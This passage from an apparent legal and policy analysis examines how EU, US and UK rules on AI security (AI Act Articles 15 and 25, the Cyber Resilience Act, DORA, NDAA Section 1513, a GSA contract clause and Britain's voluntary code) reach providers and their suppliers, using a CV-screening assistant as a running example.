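A firm that does not follow the standard would still have to explain in its technical documentation how it meets Article 15. Much of the work would be the same if it did follow the standard, because appropriate security involves identifying threats, choosing measures and testing them. The draft also seems to contain few pass/fail thresholds, so a firm that follows it will still have to set and defend many of its own. The main benefit of following the standard is less legal uncertainty, which is worth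 more to a company with five employees than to a large one with its own lawyers.

Some manufacturers face much greater pressure to follow standards. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the revised Article 43 of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product is or contains a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. A toy maker that followed cited standards on everything except cybersecurity would therefore need an outside assessor.

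No manufacturer could meet that condition today, because the only AI Act standard the Commission has cited covers quality management. If the cybersecurity standard is still missing in August 2028, even a manufacturer willing to follow it will have to pay for an outside assessment.

The postponement of the high-risk rules also supports the critics, because the legislature would have had less reason to wait for standards if firms could easily prove conformity without them. Regulation 2026/1744 mentions both a heavier compliance burden and a significant increase in costs. But higher costs do not make it impossible to prove conformity without standards, and the new dates are fixed. The rules for recruitment systems will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the Commission has cited no cybersecurity standard by then, in which case every provider will have to prove conformity without one.

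"Binding in practice" is therefore a fair description for a manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside assessor, but it exaggerates the standard's effect on the software firm. The standard also remains voluntary in law, so a regulator can penalise the firm for inadequate security under Article 15, but not for choosing a method outside the standard.

### The laboratory's position

AI laboratories that provide general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow. The AI Act's duties for these providers have applied since August 2025, but European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission instead refers providers to the Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable practical tool.

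The Code gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council state in Regulation 2026/1744. In the same regulation, they removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through an implementing act. They considered such approval unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission must still publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

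Relying on a code differs from having a legal presumption in who has to prove what. Suppose the laboratory has signed the Code and encrypts its weights as the Code requires, but the Commission suspects that its security is still too weak for the risks. The laboratory can use its work under the Code as evidence, and the Commission would probably take it seriously, but the Commission would not have to overturn a legal presumption that the laboratory complies.

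Article 41 also allows the Commission to adopt common specifications for general-purpose models, but only after it has requested a harmonised standard for them, which it has not done. For now, neither Article 40 nor Article 41 gives the laboratory a way to gain a presumption of conformity.

The laboratory's signature of the Code also gives the software firm no presumption of conformity for its assistant, because the Code covers the laboratory's duties for its model. Article 15 applies to the whole high-risk system, including the prompts, document reader and permissions the firm has added.

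### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 42 offers other routes to a presumption of compliance. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, a compliance guide, a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. Regulators also presume that the firm meets the Act's rule on suitable data if it trains its assistant on data that reflects the setting where employers will use it. This presumption does not protect the firm if someone has poisoned the data, because applications from the right country and industry can still be fake.

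In July 2026, the legislature added a third paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act. It provides that a high-risk AI system that falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule.

To use this route, the software firm must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements for both its product and its processes, such as vulnerability handling. Its EU declaration of conformity, the document in which a manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting the law, must also cover the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A declaration that dealt only with passwords and software updates would not be enough, because it would omit AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and hidden instructions.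 The route can save the firm from doing the same work twice, but it does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

"Deemed" is stronger than "presumed". If the conditions hold, a regulator cannot accept that the system meets the Cyber Resilience Act and then reject its cybersecurity under Article 15. But the regulator can still dispute whether the conditions hold, for example by showing that the declaration is wrong.

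Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment systems. A firm that wants to use the route from the day those rules apply therefore has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements before they become mandatory.

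The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The published standard sets general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, and later ones will add detailed requirements for particular kinds of product. If the Commission cites these standards in the Official Journal, a firm that follows them could be presumed to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, and could then use that compliance to satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act. In principle, it would not need to follow any standard written for the AI Act.

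Whether the software firm can use this route depends on how it delivers the assistant. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that manufacturers place on the market. It also covers remote data processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for designing that processing. The Commission's examples include cloud services for managing a smart lock and for storing recordings from a connected camera.

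| How the firm supplies the assistant | Is the route available? |
|---|---|
| The employer installs and runs the whole assistant on its own computers | Yes, if the firm meets the conditions |
| The employer installs a program that sends CVs to the firm's servers for scoring | Probably, and the firm's servers count as part of the product |
| Recruiters upload CVs to the firm's website and install nothing | Probably not |

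In the last case, the firm sells access to a service, and its servers support no separate product. The Commission's announcement mentions cloud services only as support for a product. A purely hosted assistant would therefore have to meet Article 15 by another route, even if its code and risks were the same as those of the version with an installed program.

The firm could add a small program for employers to install, perhaps one that collects CVs from their applicant databases. This might bring the assistant within the Cyber Resilience Act, but the firm would then have to meet all the Act's other duties, so doing this just for the sake of Article 15 would make little sense.

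The laboratory's hosted model is a harder case. The assistant needs it to score CVs, which is the product's main function. But the laboratory designed the model for thousands of customers and not on the software firm's behalf, so it probably does not count as the firm's own remote data processing. The firm would still have to deal with the risks of depending on the model, but the laboratory's servers would not be part of the product that the firm declares secure.

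## How requirements reach suppliers through statute and contract

Most AI security law binds the firm that sells or runs the finished system. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, binds the software firm that sells the CV-screening assistant, but not the volunteers who wrote the document reader or a company that sold the firm old job applications for fine-tuning. The laboratory has duties for its own model, but none under Article 15 for the assistant.

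Requirements can still reach these suppliers. A statute can require them to help the firm, or require the firm to check them. A customer can also use a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a supplier to meet a requirement that binds the customer, and often to pass it on to its own suppliers.

### The standard's roles and the Act's roles

ETSI assigns duties according to what an organisation does to a system, while the AI Act assigns them according to whose name is on the system and under whose authority people use it.

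| Party | Role in EN 304 223 | Role in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Developer; data custodian | Provider of a general-purpose model; supplier to the firm's high-risk system |
| Software firm | Developer; system operator; data custodian | Provider of the high-risk system |
| Employer | System operator; data custodian | Deployer |
| Volunteers | None | Exempt supplier |

The roles in the Act and in ETSI's standard don't always match. A recruitment agency that resells the assistant under its own brand is a provider under the Act but not a developer under the standard, because it has neither created nor adapted the assistant. A freelance programmer who adapts the assistant for the software firm is a developer, but puts nothing on the market and so isn't a provider.

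A customer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the new version, as Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand past applications will use far less than that.

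### How a customer becomes a provider

An employer that buys the assistant is normally a deployer, with fewer duties than a provider. But the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a customer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way for an employer to take on a provider's obligations is to put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The Act allows for contracts that allocate those obligations differently, so the employer could add its logo while the software firm agrees to keep doing the provider's work. The logo is probably not worth the risk, because it is unclear whether such a contract changes whom a regulator can pursue or only who does the work.

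A customer also becomes the provider by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An employer that picks a setting covered by the original provider's assessment has not substantially modified the system. But if the original provider assessed an assistant that only recommends candidates, and the employer connects it to a mail account so that it sends rejections by itself, the employer has probably become the provider.

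The third way is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the employer ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot instead of buying the assistant. Schnurr thinks using a general system in a high-risk area would probably make the deployer its provider. The article sets no minimum scale, so even a recruiter who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot could make the employer a provider. The employer would have a better defence if it had forbidden such use and the recruiter had ignored the rule.

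Once a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer counts as its provider but must cooperate closely with the new one. In July 2026, the EU legislature specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

The original provider does not have to share this information if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot whose terms rule out such uses could therefore take on all of a provider's duties, including those in Article 15, without any right to the information it needs to meet them. The software firm could not rely on this exception if an employer rebranded the firm's assistant, because the assistant was high-risk from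 the start.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) deals with the more common case, in which the software firm is the provider and relies on others. The firm and each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the assistant must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Before the legislature added the words "AI model" in July 2026, the provision covered a laboratory's model only as a kind of component.

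The article doesn't list what the agreement should contain. Schnurr proposes information that suppliers might share for each of the provider's duties. For the laboratory, the proposals would mean roughly the following.

| The firm's duty | What the laboratory might provide |
|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Risks it has found, what it did about them, and what it tested |
| Secure the system (Article 15) | Possible vulnerabilities, existing safeguards, updates and patches |
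| Keep logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Whether it logs the assistant's requests, and access to relevant logs |
| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Significant changes to the model, and newly found weaknesses |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents in other customers' systems that use the same model |

The last item may be the most valuable, because the software firm cannot learn from its own logs that hidden instructions have defeated another company's assistant built on the same model. Article 73 also does not require suppliers to help investigate an incident, so according to Schnurr they have to help only as far as Article 25(4) covers it.

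The firm can ask the laboratory only for information that is necessary for one of the firm's duties under the Act. Schnurr suggests that the firm should be able to ask for more about an input that strongly affects the system's risks. On that basis, it could ask how the laboratory tests its model against prompt injection, but could ask much less of a company that supplies a list of job titles.

Trade secrets also limit requests. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but, oddly, doesn't mention paragraph 4, where the laboratory would most want protection. The Act's explanatory recital 88 fills the gap by stating that suppliers' help should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. Schnurr proposes having a trusted third party check very sensitive information and report to the firm. He also suggests giving some of it to regulators instead of the firm, but concedes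 that Article 25(4) gives no stand-alone legal basis for this.

An agreement also has to settle whether the firm or the supplier initiates communication. The firm can ask about an incident it is investigating, but not about a model change it doesn't know about. Schnurr therefore recommends that the supplier both answer requests and send information unprompted.

The article requires a written agreement but doesn't require the parties to negotiate it, so the laboratory's standard terms could be enough if they specify the necessary help. Terms that offer the model "as is" and promise nothing would not be enough. The article doesn't set out what happens if the laboratory refuses to add anything, and the firm, as provider, would still have to meet Article 15.

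Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the agreement becomes compulsory for recruitment systems on 2 December 2027. A firm that signs a three-year contract with a laboratory today should still include these terms, because it will need them before the contract ends.

### How far up the chain the duty goes

Suppose the software firm gets the laboratory's model through a cloud company, and has a contract with the cloud company but not with the laboratory. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires an agreement between the firm and each supplier, including the laboratory. Schnurr points out that this is hard because a firm may not know who all its indirect suppliers are, and those suppliers may not know that their products are in a high-risk system.

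He recommends passing information along existing contracts instead. The firm would make agreements only with its direct suppliers, and each of these would get what it needs from its own suppliers. If the firm has three direct suppliers and each relies on four others, the firm needs three agreements rather than 15. This approach is weak because Article 25(4) barely covers the other 12 relationships. If the cloud company has not secured the laboratory's help in its own contract, it has nothing to pass on.

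Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Otherwise, rules for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services. For example, an assistant ranking job applicants might look up an unfamiliar university through a search engine, and the search company would not know that its service was being used for this purpose.

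The search engine example is a good argument for some limit, but the general opt-out is harder to reconcile with the law. Article 25(4) has no opt-out, although Article 25(2) does. The legislature rewrote parts of both paragraphs in July 2026 and kept that difference, which suggests the difference was deliberate. A general opt-out would also let a laboratory forbid high-risk uses in its terms while earning money from them. Schnurr anticipates this and would disregard the opt-out if a supplier with a contract concerning the system had marketed its product for high-risk uses or had knowingly accepted the use. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow duty, though he states that the views are his own.

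### The open-source exemption

Article 25(4) exempts third parties from having to sign an agreement if they make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this as one of four open-source exemptions in the Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, the legislature wanted to encourage such developers to publish standard documentation, but not to require it.

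The exemption depends on the licence rather than on the developer's size or income, so a large technology company that publishes a free document reader can qualify just as a student can. But recital 103 excludes components that a developer charges for or otherwise makes money from, including through paid technical support. If the software firm pays the volunteers for support, it may end their exemption, although it will then have a contract with them.

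Small open-source models are a less obvious case. If a university publishes a model that only recognises dates in CVs, the better reading is that the model should be exempt, because the words "components, other than general-purpose AI models" make sense only if components include models. The argument against this reading is that the exemption does not list models as a separate category, whereas the legislature now lists them separately from components in the same paragraph.

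A laboratory that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to download is not exempt, but it may not know who has downloaded the model and can hardly negotiate with thousands of people. The most practical solution would be to put the necessary information and a contact address for security questions on a public page, and refer to both in the licence.

The exemption covers only the volunteers, so if a malicious PDF takes over the assistant through the document reader, the software firm cannot use the fact that the reader was free as a defense.

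### Laws that make customers check their suppliers

Three other EU laws put the duty on the customer, much as ETSI does in its due diligence provision (5.1.2-7), but with legal force.

Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build third-party components into a product, so that the components do not compromise its security. The duty expressly covers free and open-source components that nobody supplies commercially, and it applies from 11 December 2027. If the assistant counts as a product with digital elements, the firm will have to check the document reader from that date. It could do so without the volunteers' cooperation, by finding out whether they still publish security updates, searching for the reader in public vulnerability databases, and testing it with malicious PDFs.

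Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive requires the organisations it covers, such as hospitals and banks, to manage security risks in their supply chains. They must consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier and the quality of its security practices, including how it develops software. If a hospital buys an AI assistant from a software firm that built it on a laboratory's model, the hospital has to examine the firm but doesn't have to examine the laboratory in the same way, because the laboratory is not its direct supplier. A careful hospital would still ask which model the firm uses, since a firm with excellent security practices may depend on a careless laboratory.

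In finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further and lists terms that contracts for technology services must contain. A bank that buys the assistant needs a contract that covers, among other things:

- where the supplier will process and store data, and how it will protect the data;
- how the bank gets its data back if the contract ends or the supplier goes bankrupt;
- help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance;
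- the bank's rights to end the contract, with minimum notice periods.

If a service supports a "critical or important" function, the supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect the service, take part in the bank's security testing, and allow the bank to inspect and audit the supplier. The parties need an exit plan with a transition period.

Recruitment is probably not a critical function for most banks, since they could read CVs by hand for a few weeks. But a bank that used the laboratory's model to detect fraudulent payments would probably need the full set of terms. A laboratory might therefore accept audits by a bank's fraud department but refuse them from its personnel department, although both use the same model.

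DORA's notice periods also help when a supplier withdraws a hosted model, a case that EN 304 223 does not settle. But the right to notice belongs to the bank, so the software firm has to obtain a matching promise from the laboratory. Otherwise, the firm may owe the bank three months' notice but receive only two weeks' itself.

### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's contractors

Governments can set security requirements for the AI they buy even where no general AI security law exists. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to do so. The AGORA database of AI laws includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

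Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. It must cover insider threats, data poisoning and other supply-chain risks, tampering and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements should offer protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must then amend the defence procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

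The section defines the technology it covers much more broadly than the firms it binds. "Covered" technology includes a system's source code, weights, training data and evaluation software, wherever they come from. A "covered entity" must have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. If the Pentagon bought the CV-screening assistant, the software firm would be a covered entity. The laboratory's weights would be covered technology, but the laboratory itself would be a covered entity only if it had its own agreement with the Pentagon.

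The new rules would need a flow-down clause to reach the laboratory. The Pentagon already uses one for sensitive defence information, DFARS 252.204-7012, which requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to include the same clause in relevant subcontracts. Section 1513 doesn't expressly require anything similar for AI, so the reach of the new rules will depend on how the Pentagon writes them.

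Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a progress update to Congress, which was due by 16 June 2026. A companion section, 1512, required a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, which was due by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

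Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes as far as feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. But in July 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which included outside attestation that contractors comply. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) gives the phase's planned start date as 10 November.

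Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the burden on smaller companies as a main reason for reform. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform. Outside assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. For now, contractors assess themselves against an existing NIST standard, SP 800-171, and the government checks some of them.

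Davies also argued that a certificate shows a contractor's security only at one point in time. Self-assessment has the same limit, and it removes the outside assessor who might have noticed a weakness.

The history of CMMC suggests that section 1513 will take a long time to affect suppliers. The programme began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025, nearly six years later. If the AI framework took as long, its rules would arrive in late 2031.

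Some senators want requirements to reach the largest suppliers faster. A bill by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report a vulnerability in a model within seven days of finding that it is material. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so the companies' other customers might not hear about the problems.

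### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, has moved faster. On 6 March 2026 it proposed a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for all its solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. The clause would have overridden a seller's own commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

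In June, GSA published a narrower draft for contracts in which a large language model processes government data. PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, lists four supply-chain roles in the draft: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Contractors would have had to pass the relevant obligations on to subcontractors in these roles, report incidents within 72 hours and keep government data out of model training. The draft made exceptions for models embedded in commercial products and for incidental uses.

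*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes these requirements as reaching firms that may have no part in the main contract. That contract cannot bind such firms directly, so if an agency bought the CV-screening assistant on these terms, the software firm would have to get the laboratory to accept the obligations in a separate contract. The volunteers would probably have none of the four roles, because their document reader is not a language model.

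GSA also made concessions to suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft protected trade secrets in documentation and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA could end a contract for cause. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, partly because the draft might have excluded open-source AI. One likely difficulty is that a contractor cannot pass obligations on to someone who has published a free model without signing a contract.

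GSA then issued the clause as a deviation from its procurement rules, which allows agencies to use it before formal rulemaking. The clause incorporated some of the public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Agencies therefore had a usable clause less than eight months after the first draft, while section 1513 still has no deadline after almost a year.

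Suppliers can sign a security clause and still fail to follow it. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*, a law firm's commentary on section 1513, notes that some defence contractors accepted earlier security terms without investing enough to understand and comply with them.

### One notice of a security flaw

Suppose the employer's contract requires the software firm to report any security flaw in the assistant within 72 hours of learning about it. For a version that the employer installs, the Cyber Resilience Act already requires the firm to inform affected users and the authorities if it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in the product.

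The firm can report a flaw only once it knows about it. If the flaw is in the laboratory's model, the firm depends on the laboratory's standard terms for notice. Suppose those terms require the laboratory only to post security notices on a web page, with no time limit. The employer's 72 hours then begin when the firm reads the page, which may be weeks after the laboratory found the flaw. From December 2027, the firm can use Article 25(4) to ask for better terms, but until then it can hold the laboratory only to the standard ones.

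Delays add up even when every supplier accepts the same deadline. If the firm uses the model through a cloud company, the notice has to pass from the laboratory to the cloud company, then to the firm, then to the employer. With 72 hours for each step, the employer may wait nine days. A recruiter could finish shortlisting candidates in that time. The firm could shorten the wait by subscribing to the laboratory's notices, if the laboratory lets the cloud company's customers do so.

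The parties also have to agree on what counts as a flaw. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a specific, correctable error. But every current language model will follow some hidden instructions, and a laboratory that reported each successful wording would send its customers thousands of notices. A more useful clause would cover attacks that work repeatedly on the current version and get past the safeguards the laboratory has described to its customers. It would also cover changes that make the model noticeably easier to attack.

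If the flaw is in the document reader, the requirement stops sooner, because the volunteers who maintain it have no contract with the firm and Article 25(4) exempts them. They may publish a warning, as many maintainers do, but nobody can require them to. If they have abandoned the project, the flaw may go unnoticed.

The law does require information to travel in the opposite direction. Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any correction it has written. This helps other users of the document reader if a volunteer reads the report and publishes the correction. The firm must fix its own product whether or not anyone replies. In practice, it must maintain the reader itself, pay somebody to do so, or replace it.

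### Can a small buyer bargain?

Contracts do little for a customer that cannot negotiate. A software firm with five employees accepts a laboratory's terms by ticking a box. If it asks for a notice period or an audit, the laboratory can ignore the request and lose almost nothing. The employer may have more money than the software firm, but it has no contract with the laboratory. Flow-down clauses could leave the software firm in the worst position, because it has promised the employer things that the laboratory has not promised it.

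Even very large buyers cannot always impose their terms. GSA softened its clause after suppliers objected. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies. The dispute was about use rather than security, but it shows that a laboratory can refuse terms from one of the world's largest customers. Unlike the Pentagon, a small firm that has built its product around one model may find it expensive to switch suppliers.

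Legislation arguably reduces the need to bargain. Article 25(4) requires both parties to reach an agreement, and Schnurr argues that they cannot waive this duty once it applies. The firm would therefore be asking the laboratory to do what the law requires. Under DORA, a bank may not sign a contract without certain terms, so a supplier that wants banks as customers has to offer those terms. But neither law forces a laboratory to sell. If it finds the duties too burdensome, it can stop supplying recruitment firms, and Schnurr warns that vague or excessive duties could have this effect.

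Model terms could also help. The AI Act allows the AI Office to publish free, voluntary terms for agreements under Article 25(4). A small firm could propose these without paying a lawyer to draft its own, and the laboratory would find it harder to call the request unreasonable, though it could still refuse them. The passage on model terms mentions tools, services, components and processes but not AI models, which the legislature added only to the main duty. The AI Office should cover models anyway, since laboratories are the suppliers small firms most need help negotiating with.

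Large buyers may improve the terms for other customers. Crowell & Moring expect that the Pentagon's requirements could become informal industry standards because it buys so much. This is plausible for protections that cover all of a laboratory's customers at once, such as guarding its weights. It is less likely for services that the laboratory can limit to customers who pay for them, such as audits or a dedicated security contact.

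The objection is weaker for notices of security flaws than for audits, because once a laboratory has written a notice, sending it to 10,000 customers takes little more work than sending it to one. The main difficulty is that a notice sent to so many customers will not stay secret, and a detailed one could help attackers before the flaw is fixed. The laboratory could first send a short notice with a temporary precaution, such as switching off image input, and publish the details later. Legislators could reasonably require every laboratory that sells access to a general-purpose model to do this for all its customers, whatever their size.

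Audits and access to logs take staff time for each customer, so small firms will probably continue to go without them. Such a firm can run its own tests on the model and limit what the assistant may do. It should also promise the employer only what it can deliver. For example, it can promise notice within 72 hours of learning about a flaw, but not within 72 hours of the laboratory discovering it.

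## Voluntary codes, and what makes them compulsory

When the software firm sells its CV-screening assistant to a British employer, it doesn't have to comply with any equivalent of Article 15. British data protection law requires it to keep applicants' details secure, but since January 2025 the government has relied on a voluntary code to address attacks on AI in particular.

Firms face no penalty for ignoring a voluntary code of practice, but the code can still use strict language. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses "shall" to mark "a requirement for the voluntary Code". As with ETSI's standard, these requirements apply only to firms that claim to follow the code.

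AI laboratories sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so the European Commission knows which of them have made commitments. Firms don't sign the British code, so the government would have to ask a software firm whether it follows all of the code, follows part of it or has even heard of it.

### The case for waiting

When the UK government proposed the code in May 2024, it gave three main reasons for preferring not to legislate yet. AI is developing quickly, so broad principles that officials can revise suit it better than a statute. Buyers will favour suppliers that take security seriously, which gives firms a commercial reason to follow the code. And the government will monitor uptake, so it can regulate later if the code isn't working.

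The third premise matters most, because monitoring is supposed to reveal whether the other two were wrong.

The government also wanted international agreement on baseline requirements before considering a law. That was a good reason to wait in 2024, but it is weaker now that ETSI has turned the code into a European standard with the approval of national standards bodies.

### What respondents said

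The government received 123 responses to its plan for AI cyber security between May and August 2024, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 that answered the main question, 80% supported the plan, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Each of the 12 draft principles had the support of at least 83% of those who answered. Some respondents wanted the requirements to be compulsory, but DSIT kept them voluntary, citing the overall support for its plan.

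But the question was whether to write a voluntary code and take it to ETSI, not whether a law should follow, so a respondent who wanted a law later could still answer yes. Some opponents thought no new standard was needed, while others wanted compulsory requirements immediately.

A lone academic and a large trade association also count as one response each in the percentages. One such association, techUK, has more than 1,000 member companies. In its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code and preferred to apply existing standards to AI. They also objected that a document full of requirements is a standard, whatever it is called.

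Some members worried instead that a voluntary code might not have "enough teeth" to influence the firms that most need guidance, and pointed out that firms had ignored some earlier voluntary schemes. They cited Britain's 2021 telecommunications security law as an example of good regulation. Companies don't often ask for more regulation, so their view deserves some attention, although a company that already spends heavily on security also gains if a law forces cheaper rivals to do the same.

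DSIT seems to have interpreted one result too favourably. Only 45% of respondents thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, while 32% thought it was not and 23% didn't know. DSIT called the 45% a majority and cited the level of support as a reason not to add more detailed provisions. It commissioned an implementation guide instead, which should help small firms but doesn't add any requirements.

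### Does AI change too fast for law?

Some of the code's subject matter was too unsettled to put into law. Respondents pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, and DSIT cut back the draft's provisions on testing partly for that reason. A law passed in 2024 might have required a testing method that experts have since abandoned.

Most of the code is less sensitive to new discoveries. techUK argued that secure AI and secure software overlap completely, because anyone who creates AI is creating software. techUK was objecting to a separate code, but its argument also weakens the government's first premise. If much of the advice is ordinary software security, it won't go out of date quickly. For example, a duty to keep a list of one's models, or to publish a way of reporting flaws, will still make sense in 2030.

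The voluntary route was not especially quick either. The government proposed the code in May 2024, and the text became a European standard 19 months later. Legislators can also put a general duty in a law and leave the details to a standard, as the EU did with Article 15, although the EU had to postpone its rules partly because the standards were late. Still, the speed of change justifies keeping testing methods out of a statute but not going without one.

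### Do buyers reward secure suppliers?

Buyers can reward a secure supplier only if they know what to ask for. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) covered 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build any specific security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% were unsure, so at most 28% had any such expectation. The government used these figures to argue for a code that would tell buyers what to expect. That is a fair argument, but the figures also show that the market wasn't yet doing much to reward security.

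Larger buyers have since become more demanding about security in general. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 11% of businesses required their suppliers to hold a security standard or accreditation. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share rose from 21% to 41% in a year. One large property company said it now requires new suppliers to have Cyber Essentials Plus, the version of the British scheme that includes an outside technical assessment. A small technology business was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it".

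Insurers can have the same effect. A charity in the survey said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without Cyber Essentials. A scheme can therefore become almost compulsory for some firms without a change in the law.

The certificate these buyers and insurers asked for, though, was Cyber Essentials, which covers matters such as firewalls and software updates but not hidden instructions in a CV. The UK government considered a certification scheme for AI security but thought that industry should lead it, once countries had agreed on the requirements. Such a scheme could use the method ETSI has published for assessing conformity with its standard. Until buyers recognise a certificate for AI security, a competitor that doesn't follow the code can claim to follow it, just as the software firm can.

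Firms may also have little financial reason of their own to improve, although DSIT has argued that the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. In DSIT's later survey, the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach of the year was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. An outside security test of the assistant could easily cost more than that.

These figures cover all kinds of breach, most of them phishing, and a survey of this size can miss rare disasters. They also leave out harm to other people, such as an honest candidate who loses an interview to a manipulated ranking. This further weakens the case for relying on buyers, because the buyer isn't the main victim.

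### What the surveys can and cannot show

Two official surveys have asked British businesses about AI security practices.

| | January–February 2024 | August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the survey | 350 that used AI or planned to | 2,112, of which 31% used AI, were adopting it or were considering it |
| Selection | Chosen sectors, with more medium and large firms than in the economy as a whole | Random sample, weighted to represent British businesses |
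| Had security practices for AI | About 40% of current users | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI |
| Did not | 47% of current users, with another 13% unsure | Most of the rest; a third had no plans to introduce any |

The law firm Alston & Bird highlighted the last figure in its summary of the later survey. If 24% of the 31% have such practices, they make up only about 7% of all British businesses, though most of the others don't use AI and so have none to protect.

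The two surveys do not show that practices became rarer after the code came out. The first survey's 40% covers only current AI users, while the second's 24% includes businesses that were still considering AI. The first sample was also unusually careful about security: 72% had a formal policy on cyber risks, compared with 36% of businesses in the second. Only 3% of the businesses called for the first survey completed an interview, and DSIT warned that the results do not represent businesses in general.

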